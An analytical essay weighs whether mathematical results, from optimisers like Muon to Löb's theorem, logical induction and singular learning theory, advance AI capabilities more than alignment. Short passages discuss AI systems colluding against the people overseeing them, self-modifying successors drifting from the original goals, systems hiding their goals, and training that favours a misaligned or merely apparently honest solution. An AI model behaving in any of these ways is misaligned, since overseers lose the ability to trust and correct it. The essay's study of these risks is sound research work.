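Google's video generator Veo 3, released in 2025, is a diffusion model, and the protein model AlphaFold 3 contains one. The effect of diffusion models on *c* is harder to judge, because most leading language models still generate text one word or part of a word at a time. Google showed an experimental text diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. If text diffusion models became the best at reasoning, Anderson's theorem would have a larger side effect than it has had so far.

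### Matrix iterations in Shampoo and Muon

Optimisers work from the gradient, which shows how the error depends on each parameter. Adam treats every parameter separately. But the weights of a layer form a matrix, and so does their gradient *G*, which has a factorisation

*G* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ.

*U* and *V* contain perpendicular directions, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ measure the gradient's strength in each direction. Often a few directions dominate, and training changes the weights little in the rest.

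Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer published in 2018, corrects this with the update *L*^(−1/4) *G* *R*^(−1/4), where *L* and *R* are running sums of *GG*ᵀ and *G*ᵀ*G*. With only one gradient in the sums, *L* is *U*Σ²*U*ᵀ and *R* is *V*Σ²*V*ᵀ, so the update becomes

*U*Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2)*V*ᵀ = *UV*ᵀ.

All the singular values are now 1, and training makes equal progress in every direction. But finding the roots of large matrices takes a lot of computation.

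Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released in late 2024, gets close to *UV*ᵀ without roots. The basic method repeats the step

*X* → (3*X* − *XX*ᵀ*X*)/2,

which turns each singular value *s* into (3*s* − *s*³)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. The step needs only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very fast. Günther Schulz published a related iteration for inverting matrices in 1933, and numerical analysts had this version by the early 1970s. Jordan then swapped the formula for a longer polynomial with coefficients tuned by computer. It gets near 1 sooner but never settles there, because training went just as well with singular values up to about 30% off.

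The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in February 2025 that Muon needed only about half the compute of AdamW, the standard version of Adam. It used a modified Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model it released that July. In August, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* described Muon as starting to displace AdamW. But when Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford carefully tuned all the competing optimisers, they found that the speedup of the best matrix methods over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times for models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. If that trend continues, Muon's advantage will keep shrinking as models grow, unlike the Transformer's, which increases with scale.

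### Old mathematics and new theorems

The four cases show that mathematics is useful in capability research. They are much weaker evidence that this research needs new mathematics, because most of the important theorems were decades or centuries old.

| Case | Mathematics that already existed | New work | What developers could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| μP | Sums of random numbers, wide random networks | General theorems about how wide networks learn | Fit a curve to the best settings of small models |
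| S4 and Mamba | Legendre polynomials | Update equations and fast algorithms | Use attention throughout and pay for more memory |
| Diffusion models | Reversed random processes | A practical training method | Use another kind of image generator |
| Muon | Iterations for matrices | Tuned coefficients and large-scale tests | Use AdamW and pay for more compute |

Only μP clearly depended on a substantial new theory that came before the gain. S4 also required new results, but these were applications of a well-understood subject.

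The distinction matters to a mathematician choosing a problem. Mathematicians can't withhold published results such as Legendre's polynomials, but they can choose whether to prove a new theorem or point out that an old one applies to AI. Telling an AI company about the right theorem from 1982 could have a larger *c* than proving a new one. A survey article that explains a branch of mathematics to machine learning engineers may therefore deserve more caution than original research in the same branch.

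A rough calculation turns such gains into time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. If better algorithms and data contribute a factor of 3, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then effective compute grows by a factor of 12.3 a year, and a method with a gain of *g* is worth

ln *g* / ln 12.3 years.

Muon would be worth about three months on Moonshot's figure of 2, and about two weeks on the Stanford figure of 1.1. Both durations are closer to upper limits than to estimates of *c*, because they assume that every leading company adopts the method and that nobody would otherwise have found it or something similar. Companies with the most capable models publish little about their training, so outsiders can't tell how many use any of the four methods.

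Three months is significant if the safety margin is close to zero. But Muon is one of the most successful recent optimisers, and most theorems never become part of any training method. The average *c* of a theorem is therefore likely to be very small, though a few theorems will have a much larger *c*. The four cases suggest that these exceptions come from mathematics about how a network learns, remembers or generates, since all four concern such questions and none came from a proof about what an idealised agent ought to do.

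### The argument from rigour

Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, explains in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* why capability research could get so far with so little theory. Nguyen distinguishes conceptual rigour (clear ideas and foundations), epistemic rigour (scientific understanding) and operational rigour (reliable performance in practice). Aircraft engineers need aerodynamics to design a better wing, but AI developers can train a system directly on the measures by which they judge it. With a good benchmark, they can improve the score without a theory of why the improvement works.

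Nguyen concludes that progress towards general intelligence currently favours operational rigour, while alignment depends more on conceptual and epistemic rigour. Like Kosoy, he doubts that measurements alone can show how a system will behave in new conditions, and he adds that alignment also concerns what a system must not do. His conclusion is close to Beren's asymmetry, and he reaches it by classifying kinds of research, with no branch of mathematics to promote.

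The argument is philosophical, though, and includes no measurements. Some of the conceptual rigour that Nguyen asks for is ethical, such as choosing the norms a system should follow, and theorems won't supply it. The epistemic rigour he wants for alignment includes theories that predict how networks behave in new conditions, and he names infinite-width theory, the basis of μP, as one of the few that already do something like this. This theory is the best example of the understanding that alignment needs, but it is also the clearest case of new mathematics helping capability research.

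The evidence suggests that capability research made most of its progress over the past decade without new theorems, and that when a theorem did help, there was usually a substitute. A funder can therefore expect the typical *c* of new mathematics to be small. A particular theorem about training could still be harmful, however, and this evidence can't be used to estimate *a*.

Nguyen calls the present imbalance "historically contingent". Before deep learning, theory guided much of the progress in statistical learning, because making a model bigger often made it worse. The premise could fail if those conditions returned.

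### If scaling slowed

Mertens and colleagues expect progress at the frontier could slow considerably if compute grew more slowly, because developers would have to rely more on better techniques. Gundlach and colleagues add that algorithmic progress might slow too, since most of the gains they found reach their full size only with more compute.

Slower progress would make each theorem matter more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, leaving aside the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have run at 30% a year since 2018. If compute stopped growing and only these improvements continued, a method with a gain of 2 would be worth ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years, compared with three months today. This is an extreme case, because data would probably keep improving. But it shows that *c* depends on how fast everything else is moving, so mathematics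 judged safe to publish during a boom may not be safe to publish once progress slows.

Companies would also look for different algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found so many algorithms that favour large scale because they expected more compute. If they expected no increase, they would have more reason to look for methods that save compute at a fixed scale, and to pay mathematicians to help. Dangerous AI would be further away, so alignment research would have more time. However, the comparison between *a* and *c* would become less favourable for mathematics about training.

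### If AI systems did the research

Automated research could make mathematics less important to capabilities. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, points out that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find just by testing. They could train small models on different datasets and keep whatever works, much faster than people can. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of data would slow this acceleration but not stop it.

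But experiments need compute, and automated researchers could have ideas much faster than anyone could build data centres to test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates a related limit with the formula

capability = min(*q*, *T*) × *T*,

where *q* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. If *q* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Raising *q* to 50 changes nothing until *T* rises as well. If reality is anything like this extreme case, better algorithms would have to wait for compute, whether they came from theorems or from experiments.

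If ideas were plentiful and experiments scarce, the most valuable mathematics would be mathematics that replaces experiments. μP already does this by letting developers tune a small model instead of a large one. A theory that predicted which designs would work at large scale would save far more experimentation, since many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones. Automated researchers would be able to look for such a theory and would have a strong reason to, so the fact that human researchers have managed without one is weak evidence about what automated researchers would do.

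## Logic, game theory and the theory of agents

Logic, game theory and the theory of agents contributed nothing to μP, S4, diffusion models or Muon, which is one reason people often name these branches as safe to advance. They may have contributed nothing because their theorems don't help anyone build a more powerful AI, in which case *c* should stay small. But the theorems may be useful and just hard to apply, in which case *c* is small only until someone finds a way to apply them.

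### Löb's theorem and FairBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so players who know nothing of each other's plans both defect and get 0.

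Computer programs can do better if they can read each other's code. The simplest approach is to cooperate only with an exact copy, but Levine points out that such a program would refuse to cooperate with one that differs only in formatting. FairBot, which Christiano, Yudkowsky and four other researchers analysed in 2014, instead searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Nobody can exploit FairBot by defecting, because a sound proof system never proves that a defector will cooperate.

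It is less obvious what happens when FairBot meets FairBot, since each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can code each proof as a number, so PA can express the claim that a statement φ has a proof. They write this claim □φ. Löb's theorem is:

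if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The assumption amounts to "if φ has a proof, then φ is true". Löb showed that PA can prove this only about statements that it can already prove. His argument uses Gödel's method of building self-referential sentences to construct a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ.

1. If ψ has a proof, then so does □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If ψ has a proof, then □ψ has one too, because PA can check its own proofs.
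3. Together these mean that if ψ has a proof, φ has one. In symbols, □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption, □φ → φ. So □ψ → φ.
5. PA can carry out all this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → φ, and therefore it also proves ψ.
6. Since ψ has a proof, PA proves □ψ, and step 4 then gives φ.

Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find a proof that its opponent cooperates and will then cooperate, so φ is true. This reasoning can be formalised in PA because it only concerns what two programs do. PA therefore proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. Both programs find the proof they need, cooperate and get 2 each.

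### The bounded version and its correction

FairBot may search forever. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, checks only proofs of up to *k* symbols and defects if none shows that its opponent will cooperate. In 2019 he published a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which implies that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate if *k* is large enough. Roughly speaking, the proof that they cooperate has to include *k*, but writing *k* in binary takes only about log₂ *k* digits, so the proof grows much more slowly than the limit of *k* symbols.

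In July 2026 Levine asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to audit a collection of open problems. While checking one about this theorem, the model found a gap in the published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved a bounded version for one fully specified proof system. They verified every step in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Critch had assumed that the system can confirm a proof of ℓ symbols with another proof whose length is proportional to ℓ, which is the bounded counterpart of step 2 above. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ, and showed that it is enough.

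However, it is enough only for very large budgets. Even if the proof to be confirmed had just log₂ *k* symbols, (log₂ *k*)¹⁶ would exceed any realistic *k* below about 3 × 10³². The true threshold may be far lower, and Levine lists finding it as an open problem. Searching is also slow, because an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100, and real proofs are much longer. Duclaux and colleagues call the search "computationally impractical", and worked out what their programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them.

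They also found a mistake in a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. The paper describes a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and claims that this program would cooperate with one that always cooperates. In fact, given a large enough budget, it defects against everyone. A proof of the conditional would make the program defect, and the conditional would then be true because the program does not cooperate. So the conditional is true if it has a proof, and by Löb's theorem it has one. A rule for cooperation can therefore look sensible and still fail completely, and it is better to discover this before anyone builds AI systems around such a rule.

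### Trusting other reasoners

Levine hopes this work will let AI systems reach agreements that people now need contracts, treaties and audits to enforce. Being able to learn about each other could also help AI systems collude against the people overseeing them. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, cooperation mostly rose as programs could learn more about each other.

Löb's theorem also limits how far an AI system can trust a successor. Suppose a system designs a replacement that uses the same axioms and acts on whatever it proves. To be certain that the replacement will not act on a falsehood, the original would have to prove □φ → φ for every relevant φ. By Löb's theorem it would then prove every such φ, including the false ones. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains that an agent can therefore prove only strictly weaker reasoners trustworthy. This is a problem for anyone who wants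 to keep an AI's goals intact through many rounds of improvement, or to verify a machine that reasons as well as they do.

People who only want AI to improve itself have the same problem. *An Introduction to Loeb's Theorem in MIRI Research* mentions the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. A way round Löb's theorem might let such a machine accept much better successors, so a result in pure logic could have both a large *a* and a large *c*.

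In practice, developers have used testing in place of proof. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system that rewrites itself and tests each new version on programming problems. Its score on a standard benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. Testing is good enough for raising scores but much less adequate for ensuring that every successor keeps the original system's goals, so this case gives Beren's asymmetry some support.

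Proofs checked by Lean could also have an indirect side effect, which Duclaux and colleagues mention, of providing rewards for training AI systems to prove theorems. This comes from the formalisation, though, and formalising geometry or number theory in Lean would have the same effect.

### Logical induction

A FairBot either finds a proof within its search limit or doesn't, but a system facing an unfamiliar program may need to estimate how likely cooperation is before it has a proof. Logical induction, which Garrabrant, Critch, Soares and two colleagues published in 2016, assigns such probabilities using an imaginary market.

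On each day *n*, the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every mathematical sentence. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A slow deductive process proves and refutes sentences over time. A trader is any method that chooses its trades for day *n* in time at most polynomial in *n*. A trader exploits the market if, across the worlds consistent with what has been proved so far, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it.

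This condition has many consequences. If the market kept pricing both φ and "not φ" at 0.40, a trader could repeatedly buy a share in each for a total of 0.80 and gain 0.20 without risk, because one of the two must be worth 1. In a logical inductor, the two prices must therefore approach a total of 1. Similarly, if the digits of π look random to every polynomial-time method, the price of "the *n*th digit of π is 7" must settle near 0.10 as *n* grows, because a trader who sold shares at 0.15 would earn 0.05 per share on average.

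The theory is relevant to alignment because a system must make decisions about other programs, and about its own future reasoning, before it can prove anything about them. Logical inductors learn to rely on their own later prices, which gives a kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs. In *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), Critch invites theorists who had come across this work to contribute to the control of highly advanced AI. One of his open problems is to find a theory of bounded rationality, meaning good reasoning with limited resources, that is simple enough to prove things about.

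The known algorithm is far too slow to use. Each day it takes more traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders, limits what each can lose and combines them into one. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, but the algorithm finds them by trying one set of prices after another. To limit the losses, it also has to consider every combination of truth values that deduction has not yet excluded. With 50 undecided sentences there can be 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. And because an effective trader may come very late in the list, the guarantees concern only the long run, with no bound on when the prices will become good.

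In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the theory with a related account of bounded agents that make decisions as well as predictions. None of the well-known AI systems is a logical inductor, which is consistent with Soares's remark in 2018 that machine learning researchers were not using the idea. A practical version, however, could estimate the result of a long computation without running it, or help a mathematician choose which conjectures to try to prove. Developers already train neural networks to guess which steps in a proof are promising, so there is demand for this ability. The slowness of the algorithm probably does more to keep *c* small than its subject does.

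### Agents that must contain a model of the world

If someone connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will go on cooling a room that is already too cold. An agent that still succeeded after changes like this would have to keep track of what causes what. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a theorem that formalises this intuition.

Levine illustrates it with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose that a hidden factor decides which treatment can work. If the factor is present, treatment A cures a proportion *p* of patients and B cures nobody. If it is absent, B cures a proportion *q* and A cures nobody. Experimenters intervene so that the factor is present with probability α, and they tell the agent what they have done. A now cures α*p* of patients on average and B cures (1 − α)*q*, so the best choice changes from B to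 A when

α*p* = (1 − α)*q*.

If the agent switches at α = 0.25, then 0.25*p* = 0.75*q*, so *p* is three times *q*. The experimenters learn how the agent rates the treatments without looking inside it, and they can get other equations from other interventions.

The theorem applies this trick systematically. An agent's regret is how far its score falls short of the best possible in the same situation. Suppose its regret is at most δ under every intervention in a large family, including some that hide information from it. Then, in almost all cases, the agent's choices determine a causal model of the things that affect its score. The error in this model shrinks to zero as δ does. In a later paper with David Abel, Richens and Everitt proved a similar result for agents that pursue goals in several steps. For a goal made of *n* sub-goals, the error shrinks like 1/√*n*, so a hundred times as many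 sub-goals give a tenth of the error.

This could help alignment researchers find out what a system believes. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the destination, so it puts the pizza down in traffic. Someone who could recover the map from the drone's choices might notice the mistake before the drone flew. But the experimenters must already know the agent's goal, because otherwise many combinations of a goal and a model would explain the same behaviour. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a system that might be hiding its goal, which is the kind alignment researchers would most like to examine. It also doesn't show where in the network the model is, or whether the network represents it explicitly at all.

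Capability researchers also have reason to be interested in the theorem, because they have long argued about whether an agent needs a model of its world or can manage by learning which actions work. A proof that adaptable agents must have a model might encourage companies to invest in training one. Companies might also extract the model from a successful agent and use it as a simulator to train others. But if every adaptable agent ends up with a causal model, a developer whose training already works doesn't need to change anything. So the theorem probably advances capabilities only slightly, though an AI company would still have reason to employ the people who proved it.

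### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's research programme models an agent as something that learns, and aims to prove theorems about how well it can do with limited knowledge and computing power. The measure is again regret, which is the total reward that someone who knew the environment could have earned over *T* steps, minus what the agent earned. An agent is learning if its regret grows more slowly than *T*. If the regret is √*T*, it is 10 after 100 steps, or 0.1 a step, and 100 after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 a step.

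Most theorems of this sort assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes or start again. In an environment with traps, some mistakes can't be undone, so the agent can't safely learn by trial and error. Kosoy proved a regret bound in 2019 for agents that can occasionally hand a decision to an adviser who knows how to avoid traps. The result covers only environments with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, but it directly addresses Kosoy's worry about failures that nobody survives to correct. It would also interest a company that sells factory robots, since customers would pay more for a robot that asks for help before it breaks something expensive.

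Infra-Bayesianism, another part of the agenda, gives the agent a set of probability distributions instead of one. The agent chooses the action whose worst expected result is best:

choose *a* to maximise the minimum, over all μ in the set, of the expected reward from *a* under μ.

Suppose a robot knows only that a bridge is open with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge is open and nothing if it is closed, so the expected reward is between 3 and 8. A longer road is always worth 5. If the robot chooses the option with the best worst case, it takes the road, because 5 is better than 3. A robot that assumed the middle probability, 0.55, would expect 5.5 from the bridge and try to cross.

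Two of the three routes to application that Kosoy described to Petillo lead to new learning algorithms, so *c* could be large. The research has also moved closer to what capability researchers read. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published regret bounds for decision-making with sets of distributions, extending a framework that other learning theorists had developed for reinforcement learning. An engineer is much more likely to come across those bounds than a theorem about FairBot.

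### Dynamic programming and poker

Decision theory and game theory have advanced AI capabilities before. In the 1950s Richard Bellman was working on planning problems at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. His method, dynamic programming, finds the best sequence of decisions by working backwards. If action *a* in situation *s* brings a reward *r* and leads to situation *s*′, the value of *s* satisfies

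*V*(*s*) = the maximum over *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*V*(*s*′)],

where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot earns 100 for reaching its charger. Being one step away is worth 100, two steps away 90 and three steps away 81. Once the robot has these values, it only has to move towards higher ones.

Bellman called the main weakness of dynamic programming the "curse of dimensionality". A situation described by ten quantities, each with ten possible values, needs a table of ten billion entries. In 1989 Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, which estimates these entries from experience. In 2013 researchers at DeepMind replaced the table with a neural network and trained it to play Atari games. This method, deep Q-learning, helped start the modern use of reinforcement learning. For large problems, dynamic programming had looked about as impractical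 as logical induction does now. Logical induction might develop similarly if someone trained a network to approximate a logical inductor's prices.

Regret minimisation was put to practical use more quickly. Game theorists had studied it since the 1950s, and in 2000 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published a very simple version. After each round, a player works out how much more each action would have earned so far, then chooses actions in proportion to these regrets. In rock, paper, scissors, a player with a regret of 30 for paper, 10 for scissors and none for rock would play paper 75% of the time and scissors 25%. If both players do this in a game where one's gain is the other's loss, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy.

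In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues extended regret minimisation to large games with hidden cards, by minimising regret separately at each decision. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm used this approach in Libratus, a program that beat four professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017. The poker work also indirectly influenced o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Brown later joined OpenAI and worked on o1, and he has cited the benefit of letting poker programs think for longer as a reason for that work.

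### Whether the subject or the distance keeps side effects low

If these branches were harmless because of their subject matter, their results would be of little use to capability researchers even after someone made them practical. The theorems do not pass this test very well.

| Result | What keeps it from practice | Plausible capability use if that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Löb's theorem and FairBot | Proof searches take too long | Self-improvement by proof, reliable deals between AI agents |
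| Logical induction | The algorithm tries too many prices and truth values | Good guesses about unproved theorems and unfinished computations |
| Richens and Everitt's theorem | It needs a known goal and unlimited exact queries | Copying a successful agent's model of its world |
| Kosoy's bound for traps | It covers only small, finite settings | Learning with fewer expensive mistakes |

So this work has little side effect on capabilities mostly because it is far from practice, and some researchers deliberately keep it that way. *My research agenda in agent foundations* excludes most questions about machine learning, predicts that even incremental results will take years, and says they may apply to the real world only through "a long chain of approximations". In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) finds it hard to see how experiments would help, because powerful agents don't exist yet and current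 models don't show what he wants to understand. He compares the field to the theory of computation, much of which people could have worked out without building a computer.

A critic in the comments on *Agent foundations* replied that humans and present AI models are already partly agents, and saw no reason to expect a theory that applies to neither to apply to AGI. On that view the distance makes *a* as small as *c*. Altair's comparison with the theory of computation raises a different problem. That theory was a great success, and it helped everyone who wanted to build a computer for any purpose. If agent foundations succeeds in the same way, it is unlikely to help only alignment.

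Distance can still protect the safety margin, because a side effect that arrives after dangerous AI does not reduce that margin. But the benefit to alignment is usually just as distant, except when a theorem is useful as a warning. Alignment researchers can learn from Löb's theorem at once, without running a proof search, that a system cannot prove an equally strong successor trustworthy, or that a sensible-looking rule for cooperation always defects. Like other limits, these results give an engineer little to build, so they are the best candidates within these branches for a useful *a* with a very small *c*.

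For constructive results, such as a faster logical inductor or a new learning algorithm, a low estimate of *c* may not stay accurate for long. Bellman's book on dynamic programming appeared 56 years before the Atari program, but people did all the work in between. Duclaux and colleagues produced 159,000 lines of Lean in only about two months because Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of them. Turning a theorem into a useful algorithm is harder than checking it, but if AI systems learn to do it as quickly, the gap between a constructive result and its use could close before dangerous AI arrives.

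## Learning theory, geometry and the statistics of neural networks

Mathematics about neural networks is much closer to practical use than mathematics about idealised agents, because companies already train neural networks. For example, the theory behind μP became a working method in about two years. This closeness to practice also attracts alignment researchers, who want to know what a real network has learned.

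A huge number of parameter settings can fit a large network's training data, and they can give completely different outputs on new inputs. Levine cites a proof that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labels, even random ones, on *n* points in *d* dimensions. So the number of parameters can't explain why trained networks usually do well on new data, or predict which solution training will reach.

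### Counting the good parameters

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, replaces the parameter count with a measure of how common near-optimal parameter settings are. For example, a model might have one parameter *w*, between −1 and 1, and a loss (a measure of error) of *w*². Its loss is at most ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε. This near-optimal region has length 2√ε, so it shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2).

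Now take a tiny network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. If the right output is always 0 and the inputs have an average square of 1, the average squared error is *a*²*b*². This is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a single point. With both parameters between −1 and 1, the area where the loss is at most ε is

4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

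which shrinks like ε^(1/2) log(1/ε). Compare this with the loss *a*² + *b*², which also has two parameters but only one best point.

| Loss | Share of settings with a loss of at most 0.0001 | λ | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 1% | 1/2 | 1 |
| *a*² + *b*² | 0.008% | 1 | 1 |
| *a*²*b*² | 5.6% | 1/2 | 2 |

The last two columns come from a general rule. For small ε, the volume of near-optimal settings is roughly

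constant × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(*m* − 1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and *m* is the multiplicity. A model with *d* parameters whose loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum has λ = *d*/2. In a singular model, many parameter settings compute the same function, and λ can be much smaller than *d*/2. Neural networks are singular. For example, if all the weights leaving a neuron are zero, changing the weights entering it doesn't affect the output.

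Watanabe's main theorem is about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't choose one setting. It gives every setting some weight at the start, then shifts weight towards the settings that predicted the data well. The free energy *F*ₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over the starting weights, gave to *n* training examples. A lower value means better prediction. The theorem is

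*F*ₙ = *nS*ₙ + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + a remainder that stays bounded.

Here *S*ₙ is the average surprise per example for someone who already knew the true distribution, so no model can beat *nS*ₙ on average. The term λ log *n* is the penalty for learning the parameters, and the next term reduces it slightly when *m* is above 1. With a million examples, log *n* is about 13.8. An ordinary model with 100 parameters has λ = 50 and a penalty of about 691, while a singular one with λ = 10 has a penalty of about 138. The expected error on new data from the same source is about λ/*n*, so it is also five times smaller for the singular model.

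### A simple solution that people did not intend

The same formula applies near each solution, with its own local learning coefficient. Suppose a simple solution has a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a coefficient of 30 but a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example. Over *n* examples, the complex solution gains 0.01*n* from its lower loss and is penalised 20 log *n* for its higher coefficient. A Bayesian learner prefers it only after about 20,000 examples.

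Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) warn in *You Are What You Eat* that the simple solution might be misaligned and the complex one what people intended. Training could then favour the misaligned solution for a while, even if the data correctly specify the intended behaviour. If both solutions fit the data equally well, training will keep favouring the misaligned one however much data is added, and a test drawn from the same source as the training data can't tell them apart.

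To use any of this, researchers have to measure λ in a network that is far too large for exact calculation. They estimate it as

λ ≈ *n*β × (average loss nearby − loss at the solution), with β = 1/log *n*.

They find the average by running gradient descent from the trained parameters, adding random noise and a pull back towards the start at each step. If many directions are flat, these steps barely raise the loss, so the estimate is low. For *w*², the method gives the right answer of 1/2, because the sampled values have a density proportional to e^(−*n*β*w*²), so *w*² averages 1/(2*n*β), which is then multiplied by *n*β.

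In small networks, the estimate tends to jump during training when a new internal structure forms. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used a related measurement to follow a small language model through about 50,000 training steps. It found the induction circuit, already known to interpretability researchers, and a new structure connected with counting spaces in text. Levine reports that related estimators have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter model. Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment, says it has scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. A talk abstract from the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's late-2025 programme, *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, describes the success of this sampling in very large networks as surprising and "poorly understood".

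A more serious gap is that companies train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian learning. Gradient descent follows one path from a random start and may never come near the solution a Bayesian learner would prefer. Some researchers have derived gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian rule, and some experiments support the connection, but Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, still call it a hypothesis. A low learning coefficient is therefore only evidence about which solution training will select.

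### Choosing data to steer training

Timaeus's recent work tries to control that selection through the training data, which requires knowing how each example affects the network. The classical method of data attribution inverts the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This can fail in a singular model. For example, the Hessian of the loss *a*²*b*² at *a* = 1, *b* = 0 has a row of zeros, so it has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses a covariance instead. Researchers sample many parameter settings near the trained one and check whether the loss on a given example rises and falls with the quantity they want to explain. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) applies the idea to networks that learn in stages.

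Wang and Murfet run the calculation backwards. Let d*h* be a small change in the weights given to training examples and dμ the resulting change in some measurements of the network's internal structure. To a first approximation,

dμ = χ d*h*,

where the matrix χ records the effect of each example on each measurement. Someone who wants a particular dμ can solve for the smallest d*h* that produces it.

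The most interesting test used strings of brackets. Networks were trained to recognise correctly nested strings such as (()()), but the training data left out strings like ))((, which have equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order. A network could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned.

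Wang and Murfet estimated how much each solution's learning coefficient would rise if a given training string were given more weight. If the counting rule's coefficient would rise by 3 and the nesting rule's by 1, the extra weight should favour nesting. They used these estimates to generate two new datasets and trained 100 networks on each. The networks' accuracy on the missing strings is the average share of those strings that they correctly rejected.

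| Training data | Aim | Accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 31% |
| Extra strings that make nesting more complex | favour counting | 0.4% |
| Extra strings meant to make counting more complex | favour nesting | 50% |

Both changes to the data worked in the intended direction, even though the two rules give the same label to every added string. But the second did so in a way that was not predicted, by lowering the coefficients of both solutions and lowering the nesting rule's more. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes were too large for an approximation meant for very small ones.

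Alignment researchers would like to do the same with honesty and the mere appearance of honesty, if a network could learn either one from the same data. That would be harder, because Wang and Murfet chose the strings by measuring 30 trained networks that ranged from pure counting to pure nesting, and they knew from the missing strings which was which. Nobody can yet sort advanced models so reliably into honest and deceptive ones. Removing the stricter rule was also much easier than producing it.

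### The same calculation for an engineer

Another of Wang and Murfet's experiments comes close to capability research. In a language model of 3 million parameters, they changed the weight given to words that complete a repeated phrase. With a weight of zero, the induction circuit hardly formed. With a weight of four, it formed sooner, and the model often had three induction heads instead of one or two. The equations for blocking a circuit and speeding it up differ only by a minus sign. An engineer who could identify the circuits behind good reasoning could try to make them form earlier and shorten training. Forming one circuit faster doesn't guarantee a better model, though, because extra weight on some words leaves relatively less for the rest.

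Data attribution also helps engineers choose data, which matters because better data has been one of the largest sources of past progress. But they already have cheaper ways to choose it. Gan and colleagues describe "data mixing laws", which predict a model's loss on one kind of text from the proportions *r*ⱼ of the different kinds in its training data:

loss = *c* + *k* exp(Σ *t*ⱼ*r*ⱼ).

Developers fit the constants on small models and use the result to choose the mixture for a large one. Others remove near-duplicate documents, which can speed up training and improve accuracy. Susceptibilities would have to outperform these methods to add much to the capability side effect *c*.

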